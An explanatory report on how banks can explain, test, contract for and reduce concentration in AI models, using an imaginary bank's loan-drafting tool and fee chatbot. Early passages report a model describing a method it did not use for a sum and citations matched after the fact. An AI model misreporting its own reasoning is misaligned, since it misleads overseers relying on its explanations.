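A drafting tool can link each statement to a source. If the draft cites page 7 of the furniture maker's accounts for an 18% fall in her sales, the officer can check that page. This is probably the most useful explanation an officer can get from a rented model, because checking it requires no knowledge of AI.

A citation can be correct, in that the document supports the statement, even if the model didn't use the document to produce it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat et al., 2024) found that this kind of mismatch affected up to 57% of citations in one experiment. The model had apparently produced the statement from what it already knew and then found a document to match. This matters little for a sales figure, because the officer only needs to know whether the figure is right, but it matters more for a judgement such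 as "the sector outlook is poor", because the model may not have based that judgement on the cited report.

Citations also can't show what the draft left out. Every citation could be correct even if the draft omitted a large new order, listed on page 11 of the accounts, that would have changed the officer's mind. The officer would notice the omission only by reading the accounts.

Interpretability researchers are trying to explain models by studying their internal workings. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention work on attribution graphs, which partly trace the steps inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku between a request and its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to study how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the total, while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described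 carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but not how it had reached the answer.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and most of those prompts were far shorter than a loan file. It also requires access to the model's parameters and intermediate calculations. A bank that rents a model through a cloud service receives only text, so it cannot use the method.

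An open-weight model would give the bank access to the model's internal calculations. Karvonen and Marks found the directions corresponding to race and gender in the internal calculations of several open-weight models and neutralised them. Differences in interview rates between groups then fell below 2.5% in every case. A bank that runs its own model can therefore do more to examine and correct it than a bank that rents one, if it can hire the specialists.

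### Controls that make up for a missing explanation

When a bank can't explain a model, regulators increasingly accept compensating controls that limit the resulting harm. In 2025 guidance summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the IAIS suggests that insurers choose a simpler model where the risk is high or the explanation tools are too weak. They could also use a complex model only to challenge and refine a traditional one. If an insurer does rely on a complex system, the IAIS suggests better data management and human oversight. It also wants the system to fail safely or pass the case to a person when it meets unfamiliar conditions.

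Outcome testing is the most informative control because it examines what the tool does without having to explain why. Suppose the bank takes 1,000 past files from sole traders, copies each one with a man's name changed to a woman's or the reverse, and runs both versions. The recommendation is the same in 930 pairs, favours the man in 55 and favours the woman in 15. Chance alone would split those 70 differing pairs roughly equally, and would almost never produce a split this uneven. The bank therefore knows that the tool treats women worse, even though no draft mentioned gender.

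The test detects only the differences the bank thinks to look for, and it does not explain why the bank refused the furniture maker. A bank might also pass the test on names but still treat women worse because of other details in their files, such as a career break.

A bank can also limit the tool to loan renewals, where the bank has years of repayment data to compare with the draft, and leave first-time borrowers to its officers. Or it can require a person to decide any refusal. The evidence on human approval suggests that an officer who reads the model's draft first may adopt its reasons, so the officer should record a view of the accounts before opening the draft.

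The arrangement that best protects the customer's right to reasons is to separate the decision from the writing. For the furniture maker it could work like this:

1. The language model extracts sales, debts and missed payments from the accounts.
2. An officer confirms the figures against the documents.
3. A simple scorecard adds up points for each figure and recommends a result.
4. The officer decides, and records any reason for departing from the scorecard.
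5. The language model drafts a letter from the reasons that the scorecard and officer have recorded.

If an applicant lost 30 points for two missed payments and fell 20 points short of passing, the bank can tell her so. She can dispute the missed payments, and anyone can recalculate the score. The language model saves time at the start and end of the process, and the officer can check its work at both stages.

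The separation breaks down easily, however. Suppose the vendor adds a feature that reads the business plan and rates "management quality" from 1 to 10, and the bank feeds that rating into the scorecard. The scorecard still looks simple, but nobody can explain how one of its inputs is produced. The bank could refuse the furniture maker because her management scored 3, without knowing why it scored 3. An examiner should ask where each input came from as well as how the scorecard combines them.

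### Trading explanation for performance

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would allow banks to use some poorly explained models in important decisions. In general, they think banks should use inherently explainable models for critical activities, or at least explain opaque ones with a suite of methods. But they propose that regulators openly recognise a trade-off between explainability and performance. A bank could then use a complex model that falls short of the explainability standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models.

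The bank would have to compare its complex model with simpler challenger models under varied conditions. Suppose each model approves 10,000 loans. If 500 borrowers default under the simple model and 480 under the complex one, the difference could easily be chance. If only 400 defaulted under the complex model, the difference would be hard to attribute to chance.

Regulators would grant the exemption only where the gap in explainability is limited, and they would consider how risky the use is. In return, the bank would accept extra safeguards. These could include constant monitoring, frequent internal and external tests of whether the model gives stable results, and circuit breakers that automatically halt the model in extreme conditions. For uses that could seriously harm the bank or its customers, regulators could require the bank to be ready to stop using the model as soon as a relevant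 flaw appears.

They suggest tighter limits on models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, because an error that made the figure too low would weaken the bank. A regulator could allow complex models only for certain types of loan or set a higher floor under the result. If the standard method gives 100 and the existing floor is 72.5, a bank whose model produces 60 has to use 72.5. A stricter floor of 85 would reduce both the bank's gain from using an opaque model and the harm if the model were wrong.

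Critics of opaque models object that an exemption like this lets lenders use them in credit decisions on terms that favor the lender. The lender gets lower losses, while an applicant refused by mistake is denied a loan and can't identify the error. The lender's evidence is also incomplete because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so a model with an excellent record on approved loans can still turn away thousands of good borrowers.

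The critics also doubt that the trade-off is real. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that lenders and courts should use models that people can read, because these often perform about as well on data arranged in tables. Her team had built one for a credit-scoring competition, and it roughly matched the best opaque models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge in a note that Canada's banking regulator and a research institute have also questioned whether complexity always improves accuracy. An FSB case study recounted by Freas and colleagues supports these doubts. A large bank built a machine-learning trading model that it expected to beat its existing one. The new model didn't consistently do better and was harder to evaluate, and the bank postponed it.

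Supporters can reply that a ban would also harm some applicants. A simple scorecard depends heavily on credit history, which many people in India and Kenya don't have, and a complex model that uses other data might approve some of them. Human decisions aren't transparent either. An officer who rejects an applicant because of their neighbourhood can give "irregular income" as the reason, just as a machine can. Under the proposal, the bank would also have to prove that the complex model is better, so if Rudin is right about a particular kind of loan, the bank won't qualify.

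That reply is fairly convincing for a machine-learning scorecard with a few dozen named inputs, because a bank can test the scorecard against repayments and roughly explain its results with Shapley values. It is weak for a language model that a bank rents from a supplier and uses to recommend refusals, because the model's outputs are much harder to explain, the supplier can change the model, and repeated runs may give different answers. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues seem to accept this, since they conclude that opacity may limit language models to low-risk activities. Their proposal therefore gives little support to a bank that wants a chatbot to decide who gets a loan.

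It also leaves the customer's position unclear, because a waiver from the supervisor doesn't give the furniture maker a reason. A regulator that adopts the trade-off should still protect her right to reasons. It could require every refusal to rest on facts about the applicant that an employee can point to in the file, whatever model the bank used. An examiner with no training in machine learning could check this by picking 20 refusal letters and asking the bank to show the page in the file that supports each reason.

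## Controlling models bought from outside suppliers

When a bank uses an outside supplier's model, regulators hold the bank responsible for what the model does, such as a chatbot misquoting a fee. Singapore's final guidelines make firms accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even if third parties develop, operate or provide it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). India and Brazil apply the same principle to bought-in technology in general.

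A bank can correct a mistake made by a supplier's model and accept a penalty, but preventing the mistake is harder. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large banks and securities firms, told the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in July that a bank alone can't control risks deep in its supply chain. But the bank can decide whether to buy a tool, what to use it for, what to check and when to switch it off. Holding the bank responsible is fair only if it is willing to go without tools it can't control.

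### What three countries require

India's main rules on this subject are the RBI's 2023 directions on outsourcing IT services. Brazil's are in Resolution 4,893, on cybersecurity and cloud services. Singapore's 2025 draft guidelines dealt specifically with AI suppliers, and Sanganeria summarises their proposals.

| Subject | Singapore: draft AI guidelines | India: IT outsourcing directions | Brazil: Resolution 4,893 |
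|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Audit rights in contracts | Bank and RBI can inspect the supplier and its subcontractors | Bank receives independent audit reports; central bank has access to data and documents |
| Changes | Notice when a supplier introduces AI | Nothing specific to AI models | Nothing specific to AI models |
| Data location | Not a headline item | In India where other RBI rules require it | Contract names the countries |
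| Subcontractors | Assessment of the supply chain | Bank approves them in advance | Supplier notifies the bank |
| Testing | On the bank's own data, with extra tests where the supplier discloses too little | Nothing specific to AI models | Nothing specific to AI models |
| Exit | Contingency plans | Exit strategy and termination rights | Supplier hands over the data, then deletes it |

The Indian and Brazilian rules are binding, but they mainly address breakdowns and data leaks. An Indian bank must ask whether an interruption or a leak would seriously harm its business or customers. A chatbot that misquotes fees causes neither, so a bank could follow the outsourcing rules carefully without ever testing the chatbot's answers.

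Another gap in India's directions is that they exclude software that a bank buys on a licence or subscription, along with the vendor's upgrades to it. This exclusion could arguably cover a chatbot that a vendor runs in the cloud and sells by monthly subscription. Brazil's resolution is clearer, because its definition of cloud services includes applications that a supplier runs over the internet. The RBI could settle the question by adding a sentence if it adopts its committee's proposed AI additions to the directions.

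Singapore's approach fits language models better because it calls for testing their output. In its December 2024 review of banks, MAS called for "compensatory testing" of third-party AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted MAS artificial intelligence model risk management observations for financial institutions*. However, Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* records that the draft treated supplier controls as life-cycle controls, which firms don't have to meet until October 2028.

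### Checks before buying

*Boas práticas para a contratação de sistemas de inteligência artificial*, a contracting guide from the Brazilian capital markets association ANBIMA, is a useful starting point for buyers. Under the guide, a buyer should first set a measurable goal, such as cutting the average wait for customer service by 20% within six months, and check that its own data and computers are good enough. It should then compare suppliers.

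ANBIMA tells buyers to look at a supplier's governance as well as its technology. The buyer should ask which data the system uses, how often the data change and who keeps them up to date. It should also find out how to report errors and whether the supplier will help with a regulator's inspection. In Brazil, a bank that uses a foreign supplier must check whether the central bank has a cooperation agreement with the supervisor in the supplier's country. If there is none, the bank needs the central bank's authorisation and must apply at least 60 days before signing.

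According to GFMA, the few companies that supply most of the language models in finance give no access to their training data, testing methods or validation data. A small bank can read a developer's published documentation for a model, but it won't cover how the model handles the bank's fee schedule.

The bank will probably get more from the software vendor, which has fewer customers and needs the sale. It should ask which exact model version the vendor uses, whether the vendor has pinned that version, which cloud company runs it, and who at the vendor receives the developer's notices. A vendor that can't answer these questions is unlikely to notice a change to the model before its customers do.

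A trial can replace some of the missing information. The bank could take 300 real questions from its call centre, remove the names and compare the chatbot's answers with the correct ones. If all 300 are right, the bank can be about 95% confident that the error rate on similar questions is below 1%. The questions should include badly spelled ones and every language the chatbot will serve, because a trial using only well-written English would be too easy.

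### What to put in the contract

Banks often have to accept a supplier's standard terms without negotiating. These terms are typically in English and written for customers worldwide. ANBIMA warns that they may exempt the supplier from almost all liability, guarantee no minimum level of service and allow the supplier to train models on customers' data. Even large institutions can struggle to change them, and GFMA likewise doubts that banks have the bargaining power to manage the risk through contracts.

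The table shows what the imaginary bank might ask for, the answer it might get and what it could do instead.

| Term | Request | Likely answer from a large developer | What a small bank can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit access | Inspection by the bank and its regulator | An outside auditor's report, but no visit | Check that the report covers the service it is buying; inspect the vendor |
| Model changes | 30 days' notice of any change | Notice before retiring a version, but not of smaller changes | Pin the version and test it every night |
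| Data use | No training on the bank's data | Depends on the plan; standard terms may allow it | Buy a plan that excludes training; remove customers' names first |
| Data location | Processing only in named countries | A choice of regions, which may not include the bank's own | Keep restricted data out of the tool |
| Subcontractors | A right to refuse them | A list, and the right to leave | Make the vendor list every company that receives data |
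| Incident notice | A call within hours | Notice "without undue delay" | Get the vendor to commit to a deadline; watch the service itself |
| Exit | Time to move, and return of all data | A short notice period and a standard download | Keep its own copies and a simpler service ready |

Some requests are legal requirements, and for those the bank can't settle for the alternative in the last column. An Indian bank must report a cyber incident to the RBI within six hours of its IT supplier detecting it, so the supplier can't take two days to tell the bank. In Brazil, if a developer won't give the central bank access to data and documents, a bank may have to buy the model through a cloud company or vendor that will, or choose another product.

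Where the law leaves room, ANBIMA recommends three steps. The bank first checks whether the standard contract allows an addendum. If it doesn't, the bank asks for clarifications and extra commitments by email or in a separate document. It then records the risks that remain and has its risk, compliance and legal teams approve them. A signed addendum is much better than an email, because many standard contracts include a clause that cancels promises made outside the contract.

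The contract's clause on model changes should cover new standing instructions, a stricter filter and a different way of searching the fee schedule, as well as a new model, because any of these could change an answer. The bank should ask for notice of each change and time to run the old and new versions side by side. The supplier can promise this for its own software, but for the model itself it can only agree to pass on what the developer tells it. Urgent security fixes need an exception, with notice as soon as the fix is in place.

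ANBIMA warns against vague permissions to use data, such as for "improvement of the system". These could break Brazil's data protection and bank secrecy laws. The chatbot doesn't need a customer's name to explain a repayment charge, so the bank can remove names and account numbers before a question leaves its systems. Hiding the customer's identity is harder with the loan-drafting tool, because a company's accounts may identify it even without its name.

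Banks often can't do everything their exit clauses provide for. GFMA asked the FSB to be realistic about these clauses because a firm may have no good substitute for its AI system. It also pointed out that each major provider has its own safety controls and logs, which a customer can't easily take to another provider. A small bank can reduce this problem by keeping its instructions, documents and test questions in its own files. It can also fall back on methods that don't use AI. Customers can read the fee schedule on a web page or phone the call centre, and credit officers can write assessments themselves, as long as some of them have kept in practice.

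ANBIMA describes its checklist as an ideal, and a bank may go ahead without meeting every point if it documents and limits the risks. If the risks are high and the bank can do little about them, the contract may be incompatible with its legal duties. ANBIMA advises the bank in that case to look for a supplier with more flexible terms or local support.

### Testing what the supplier won't explain

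ASIFMA (2026), the Asian securities association, asked MAS when a supplier's disclosure counts as "inadequate" and so triggers compensatory testing. Under a strict standard, almost every commercial language model would need this testing. A more practical approach is to list each missing fact and ask whether a test could make up for it.

If the developer won't say which languages it trained the model on, the bank can test the model in the languages its customers speak. If the developer won't say how it checked for bias, the bank can change the names in old loan files and compare the results. But testing the model's answers can't show whether the developer keeps the bank's questions, trains on them or sends them to another country. The bank needs a contractual promise on those points, or it must avoid sending sensitive data.

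Singapore's banks have published a practical handbook on such controls. It covers guardrails, which are safeguards that a bank sets up in advance to prevent or limit harm. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* explains that the banks drew on more than 30 of their own uses of generative AI, identified the most common risks and matched guardrails to them. A spreadsheet accompanying the handbook lists specific controls and shows where each belongs in a system's life cycle.

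One of the handbook's two case studies covers document extraction and summarisation, which is close to what the loan-drafting tool does. The other covers writing code, so a bank with a customer chatbot would have to adapt the general advice. The bank should also work out who runs each guardrail. If the vendor's filter checks the fees, an update could change the filter and the model at the same time. A check that runs on the bank's own computers stays the same until the bank changes it.

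### The night the chatbot changes

The imaginary bank charges 2% of the remaining balance when a customer repays a loan in the first two years, and 1% after that. Its chatbot answers 10,000 questions a week, of which 400 are about early repayment. It gets about 1% of these wrong.

The vendor's software requests the model by a general name, without a version date. One Monday night the cloud company points that name at a newer version. The new model writes more smoothly but sometimes reads the wrong row of the fee schedule. A customer who is 18 months into a loan and owes $5,000 asks what it would cost to repay early. The charge is $100, but the chatbot tells her $50. The error rate on early-repayment questions rises to 12%, or 48 wrong answers a week.

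| Control | What it does | Wrong answers before the bank can act |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | Keeps the old model in service | No extra ones until the developer retires it |
| 30 days' notice | Lets the bank test the new model first | No extra ones, if the bank does the test |
| Fee calculated by ordinary software | Stops the model from supplying the amount | Almost none |
| Nightly test | Detects the rise in errors | About 7 |
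| Weekly sample of 100 chats | Has a 38% chance of including one of the 48 | Probably more than 48 |
| Complaints | Alert the bank when customers notice | About 200, if the first complaint takes a month |

The nightly test would have caught the error soonest without any help from the supplier. Each night the bank sends the chatbot 50 questions about early repayment and compares the answers with the correct amounts. Three or more answers would be wrong on about one night in 72 at the old error rate, but on 95% of nights at the new one. The bank would almost certainly know by Tuesday or Wednesday morning.

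A bank should put most of its test questions where a wrong answer would cost customers money. If the bank tested every kind of fee and asked only ten questions about early repayment, the chance of at least three wrong answers on that subject would fall to about 11% a night. The bank should also vary the wording of its questions so that the vendor can't tune the chatbot to a fixed list.

Complaints would be the least reliable way to detect misquoted fees. A customer who is quoted too low a fee will complain only when the real charge arrives, perhaps weeks later, while one who is quoted too high a fee may keep the loan, pay more interest than necessary and never find out.

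The bank could have avoided most of the trouble by having its own software look up the loan, calculate the $100 and insert it into the reply, so that the model wrote only the sentence around it. The bank would still need the nightly test, because the model could misunderstand the question or give bad advice about the loan in the same message.

Someone must be able to act when the alarm goes off. The duty manager could turn off fee answers and send customers who ask about fees to the web page, while the rest of the chatbot keeps working. The vendor could return to the old version if it is still available. The bank could use the logs to find customers who have received wrong amounts since Monday and contact them before they rely on the answer.

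### Running a model in-house

Running an open-weight model on its own machines would protect the bank from updates made without notice and keep customers' data in-house. It would also remove many of the contract problems, including those involving the foreign data centre and the subcontractors.

A bank that ran a model itself would take over work from the supplier, starting with finding enough memory. A model needs about two bytes for each parameter in a common format, so one with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes and fits on a single good graphics card. One with 120 billion takes 240 gigabytes and needs several expensive cards. Storing each parameter in half a byte would reduce that to 60 gigabytes, but it can make the model less accurate, so the bank would have to test the compressed version again.

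A small bank would probably spend more running its own model than renting one. The chatbot's 520,000 questions a year, at 3,000 tokens each, come to 1.56 billion tokens. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, renting the model would cost $1,560 a year. One machine at $2 an hour would cost $17,520 a year, and the bank would need a second in case the first failed. Salaries would cost far more than either, because the bank would need at least two people who understood the system so that one could fix faults while the other was on holiday.

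A bank that downloads a model and runs it itself is also responsible for security. Its staff must get the model from the real developer, check that nobody has altered the file, and keep the software around it up to date. They must control who can use the model and read its logs. If the developer discovers a weakness, it may publish a new version, but the bank must install it. The licence will probably disclaim responsibility for errors.

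A downloadable model isn't necessarily transparent. As GFMA told the FSB, open-weight developers may release the parameters without the training code or data. It also argued that openness alone doesn't determine whether a model increases risk or reduces dependence on a vendor. This caution is reasonable because a bank that downloads a model but hires one consultant to run it may depend on the consultant as heavily as it used to depend on the cloud company.

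For many small banks, the best compromise may be to have a cloud company host an open-weight model. The bank could name the exact version in the contract and keep a copy of the model file. If the cloud company raised its price or withdrew the service, the bank could move the same model elsewhere without redoing all of its validation. The bank would still have to trust the host with its data and check that the host was running the right file.

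The loan-drafting tool is a better candidate for in-house use than the chatbot. It handles confidential accounts but processes only about 300 applications a month, and an officer can wait an hour for a draft if the machine fails. The chatbot has to answer customers at midnight, and most of the questions it receives contain little confidential information.

### What the industry asked for

ASIFMA asked MAS to apply the supplier rules only to AI that a firm procures itself. The draft also covered services that add AI later and AI that suppliers use in their own work. ASIFMA argued that almost every supplier will soon use some AI, so a firm would have to assess a huge number of contracts, many involving systems that it can't see or configure.

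A bank gains little from testing the AI that its stationery supplier uses to sort invoices. But the proposed limit would also exclude a chatbot that a call centre starts using to answer the bank's customers. The harm to a customer is the same whichever company bought the software. It would be better to base the limit on what the AI does and cover any supplier's AI that deals with the bank's customers, handles their data or influences a decision about them.

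The association's proposals on notice would have different effects on the imaginary bank. One would concentrate the duty to notify on general-purpose AI providers that have a direct contract with the firm. The bank has a contract only with the software vendor, not the model developer, so it might have received no notice of Monday's change under this version. Another would cover high-impact services and those marketed as AI tools for giving advice or dealing with customers. This would include the chatbot but spare the bank many notices about minor tools such as spelling checkers.

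ASIFMA also objected to a separate materiality test for AI, because firms already assess how badly a supplier's failure would affect them. This is a fair complaint about paperwork. One form could serve both purposes if the existing test also counted a service as failing when it keeps running but gives wrong answers.

The Investment Company Institute (2026), a US-based fund association, opposed AI-specific guidelines altogether. It told MAS that existing rules already require fund managers to give accurate information and keep their systems secure whatever technology they use, and that detailed AI guidelines could discourage useful tools. It preferred shared industry guidance like Project MindForge. The existing rules make a firm responsible for a wrong answer, but they are less helpful to a firm that wants to know how to check a model its supplier won't explain.

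MAS still issued the guidelines, and its clearest concession was a longer timetable. ASIFMA had accepted a 12-month transition if MAS provided checklists and templates, but suggested more time for complex areas, including third-party governance. MAS also let firms decide how best to meet the expectations given the nature and scale of their AI use, as Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

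The industry seems to have lost the argument over the scope of responsibility. CNA reports that firms are accountable for AI that third parties operate in the services they deliver, which would include the call centre's chatbot. MAS could still expect lighter checks where a firm has little control.

### Duties for developers

The associations also wanted suppliers to do more. ASIFMA said that providers should remain accountable for what they control, and proposed that MAS and the industry discuss how to divide responsibilities. GFMA asked the FSB to encourage suppliers to publish standard documents about their models and data, and to disclose important model changes promptly. But the FSB's practices are voluntary, so they could not oblige a developer to do any of this.

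The practical case for placing duties directly on developers is that they already have the information. If the 162 Brazilian institutions that used AI in early 2025 each spent five days working out how a new model version differed from the old one, they would spend 810 days in total. The developer could give all of them a large part of the answer in one document. Each institution would still have to test its own tool, but it would know where to focus its tests.

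Banks have an interest in this argument because it would relieve them of any duties that move to developers. Developers can argue that they don't know what a bank's fee schedule contains or how its vendor has set up the chatbot. A developer that had warned everyone about the new version would have little reason to accept liability for the bank's failure to test it. The fairest division is probably to make developers responsible for disclosing facts that only they know, such as when a model changed and what happens to customers' data, and to leave the bank responsible for how it uses the model.

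Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required most developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build products on them. Brazil's AI bill distinguishes developers and distributors from firms that use AI, and ANBIMA expects most financial institutions to be classed as users. GFMA points to Britain's law on critical suppliers to the financial sector as another possible way to get information from suppliers, although it notes that financial rules in other countries often don't apply to suppliers directly.

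A central bank that can't wait for such a law could require banks to include the EU's documentation list in their contracts with model developers. Developers will already have written most of this material for Europe, so they would find it hard to cite cost as a reason for refusing it to a bank in Nairobi. Getting developers to give notice of model changes would take more bargaining power, which regulators in India, Brazil and Kenya could gain by agreeing on one standard clause.

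## Measuring and reducing dependence on a few model providers

A bank can pin its model version, test its chatbot every night and keep a fallback ready, and still lose the service on the same day as all its competitors. Suppose each of ten banks reasonably decides that it can do without its loan-drafting tool for one day a year, because officers can write assessments by hand and impatient applicants can go to another bank. If all ten rent the same model, they all lose the tool on the same day, and applicants who switch to another of these banks face the same delay.

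Concentration risk is the risk that many institutions fail together because they depend on the same few suppliers or models. A bank can't measure it from its own records because it doesn't know what other banks have bought. GFMA, the large banks' association, asked the FSB to treat concentration as a problem for the whole system rather than something for each firm to manage. This would mean less work for GFMA's members, but they are right that only an authority can collect the information.

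### Three ways banks can fail together

Dependence on a supplier does harm most simply when the service has an outage or the supplier withdraws it. On 31 July 2024 a ransomware attack hit C-Edge Technologies, which runs banking software for small Indian banks. The operator of India's retail payment systems disconnected C-Edge to protect the rest of the network, and about 300 co-operative and rural banks lost access to those systems until the next day. Press reports put these banks' share of payment volume at about 0.5%, so the effect on the national system was small, but customers with no account elsewhere couldn't make electronic payments.

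Banks can also make the same error even when every system is running. Suppose five banks each use a model that has a 5% chance of missing a new fraud pattern. If the models' errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. A fraudster who gets past one bank will almost certainly fail at another, and that bank can warn the rest. If all five banks use the same model, the chance that they all miss the pattern is 5%.

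Most real cases lie between these two. Suppose the five models are different, but all of them miss the same 2% of fraud patterns because those patterns are so rare in everyone's training data. Each model still misses 5% overall. All five fail together about 2% of the time, which is much closer to the result for a single shared model than for independent ones.

Finally, banks can do damage by making similar decisions, even if no model is wrong. Suppose ten banks lend equal amounts to restaurants, and eight of them use drafting tools built on one model. After a weak quarter, the tools' drafts all become more cautious about restaurants. Each of the eight banks cuts its new lending to restaurants by 25%, so total new lending to restaurants falls by 20%. If only one bank had done this, the total would have fallen by 2.5%, and the other nine could have taken on its customers. Some restaurants close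 for lack of credit, and their defaults then make the caution seem justified.

The RBI committee warned of this kind of herding, and of credit models that rely on past patterns and abruptly tighten lending in a crisis. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) presents a mathematical model of the same problem in cross-border lending. In this model, algorithmic lenders steady the flow of money if they differ enough for their forecasting errors to cancel out. Lenders that are too similar still steady it in calm times but amplify the shock in a crisis, and this happens at lower levels of similarity in weaker economies. A regulator that looked only at calm years could therefore conclude that shared models were helping. Similar models can also push traders in the same direction.

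### Counting suppliers at the right layer

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and one with a hundred equal suppliers scores 100. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US competition authorities treated markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Suppose ten equal banks buy chatbots from five software vendors, two banks to each vendor. Each vendor has 20% of the market, so the index is 5 × 20², or 2,000. If four of the five vendors build on the same foundation model and the fifth uses another, the models have 80% and 20% of the market, and the index for models is 80² + 20², or 6,800. A regulator that asked each bank only for the name of its vendor would miss the higher concentration among models.

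The same ten banks can look quite different at each layer:

| Layer | Shares | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | Five with 20% each | 2,000 |
| Cloud company | 60% and 40% | 5,200 |
| Foundation model | 80% and 20% | 6,800 |
| Developer's home country | 100% in one country | 10,000 |

The layer that matters depends on what might go wrong. It is mostly the cloud company for an outage, the foundation model for a shared error, and the developer's home country for a foreign export ban.

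The index also depends on how the regulator weights the banks. Counting each bank equally, as here, is suitable for estimating how many banks would need help. To assess financial stability, the regulator should weight banks by their assets or payments, as the C-Edge case suggests. It should also exclude trivial uses, since a market where every bank summarises memos with the same model scores 10,000 even though this dependence poses no threat.

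The index also doesn't measure how hard it is to switch models. The banks might switch in a day if the vendors' software already works with both models. Switching could take six months if every bank has to retest its tools from scratch, but the index would still be 6,800.

### What regulators have measured so far

The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) sets out how authorities could track these risks. It draws on 28 survey responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. Many of them ask firms how much of their AI comes from outside suppliers, but only a few try to identify which of those services are critical. Several look at which suppliers firms use most, though there is little sign that any have studied in depth how easily firms could replace them.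 Few collect data on whether AI makes firms' decisions more alike.

The report's case study divides the generative AI supply chain into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, foundation models and applications. Chips are the most concentrated layer. Large technology companies increasingly operate in several layers and bundle their services, so a bank that wants to change its model may have to change its cloud provider too. Low-cost open-weight models work against this lock-in.

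The case study also suggests indicators that authorities could track, including the number of critical services that depend on one supplier, firms' exposure to AI services from particular countries, and the time and cost of switching. An authority could collect most of these through an ordinary survey if it asked firms to name their suppliers.

Some of the best public data on provider concentration comes from Britain. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which the Financial Stability Board cites, the top three model providers made up 44% of the providers that firms named, up from 18% in 2022. The top three cloud companies had about three-quarters of cloud use. These shares imply a Herfindahl index of between about 650 and 1,940 for models and roughly 1,900 or more for cloud companies. The model figures cover every kind of AI, including simple scoring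 tools, so those for generative AI alone could well be higher.

British firms rated only about 12% of their foundation model uses as highly material. An outage in 2024 would therefore have been mostly a nuisance, with staff answering questions that a chatbot usually handled. Outages could quickly become more serious if banks let the same models approve loans or move money.

India and Brazil have published nothing comparable. Nobody can calculate an index from their central banks' surveys because the surveys omit the names of the foundation models in use.

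### How often different models make the same mistake

Spreading banks across several developers protects them from one developer's outage. But models from different developers often make the same mistakes, and using several developers doesn't protect banks from those.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

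Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Based on the study's regression, two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong option about 74% of the time. Banks tend to buy the most accurate models they can afford, so they may also be choosing the models most likely to make the same mistakes.

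In one unusual case, a Google model and a model from the software company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models, and they don't explain the match. A supervisor who found a similar match between two vendors' products would have good reason to ask both vendors what their products run on.

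*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that some of this agreement comes more from the questions than from the models. Suppose two models each get 5% of easy questions wrong and 55% of hard ones, and half the questions are hard. Each is wrong 30% of the time overall, so multiplying the two rates predicts that both will be wrong on 9% of questions. The real figure would be about 15%, even if neither model's error on a given question made the other's more likely. When five banks all miss a fraud, whether the models are alike or the fraud is hard to spot makes no difference to their customers, but it matters a lot for the remedy, because switching models won't help with a fraud that is hard for all of them.

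Similar caution applies to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors, but it defines an error as the gap between the forecast and the outcome. By this measure, two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any misconception.

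*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) uses the correlation between forecasters' errors to calculate how many independent forecasters a group is worth. If N forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the group is worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. Ten copies of one model had a correlation of about 0.7, so they were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. For models from different families, the correlation was about 0.4, which makes ten forecasters worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even a thousand forecasters would be worth no more than 2.5.

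The correlation between copies of a model may come partly from the last stage of training, when developers usually push the model towards the answers that people prefer. In the experiments, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one family of models. However, the models were small, and the questions came from a test of popular misconceptions, where shared mistakes are especially likely.

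Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found the same link with capability in newer models. They gave seven models 64 simulated trading situations and removed the part of each decision that was a sensible response to price. The remainder was more alike in pairs of more capable models, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. Averaging any number of models could at most halve the variance of that remainder, from 0.021 to 0.010. Seven models make only 21 overlapping pairs, which would be weak evidence alone, but the result agrees with the much larger study by Kim and colleagues.

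A regulator can build these correlations into its measure of concentration. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026), a study of farms that take advice from the same models, concludes that the Herfindahl index captures the risk only under explicit assumptions. If models make correlated errors, the calculation has to include how each pair's errors move together. A simple version for banks multiplies the shares of every pair of models by their correlation and adds the results to the ordinary index. With a correlation of 0.4:

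| Market | Ordinary index | Index with correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, with 80% and 20% | 6,800 | 8,080 |
| Five models, with 20% each | 2,000 | 5,200 |

Moving from two models to five cuts the ordinary index by 71%, but the adjusted index by only 36%. The ordinary index is still the better guide to outage risk, as long as the developers don't all use the same cloud company.

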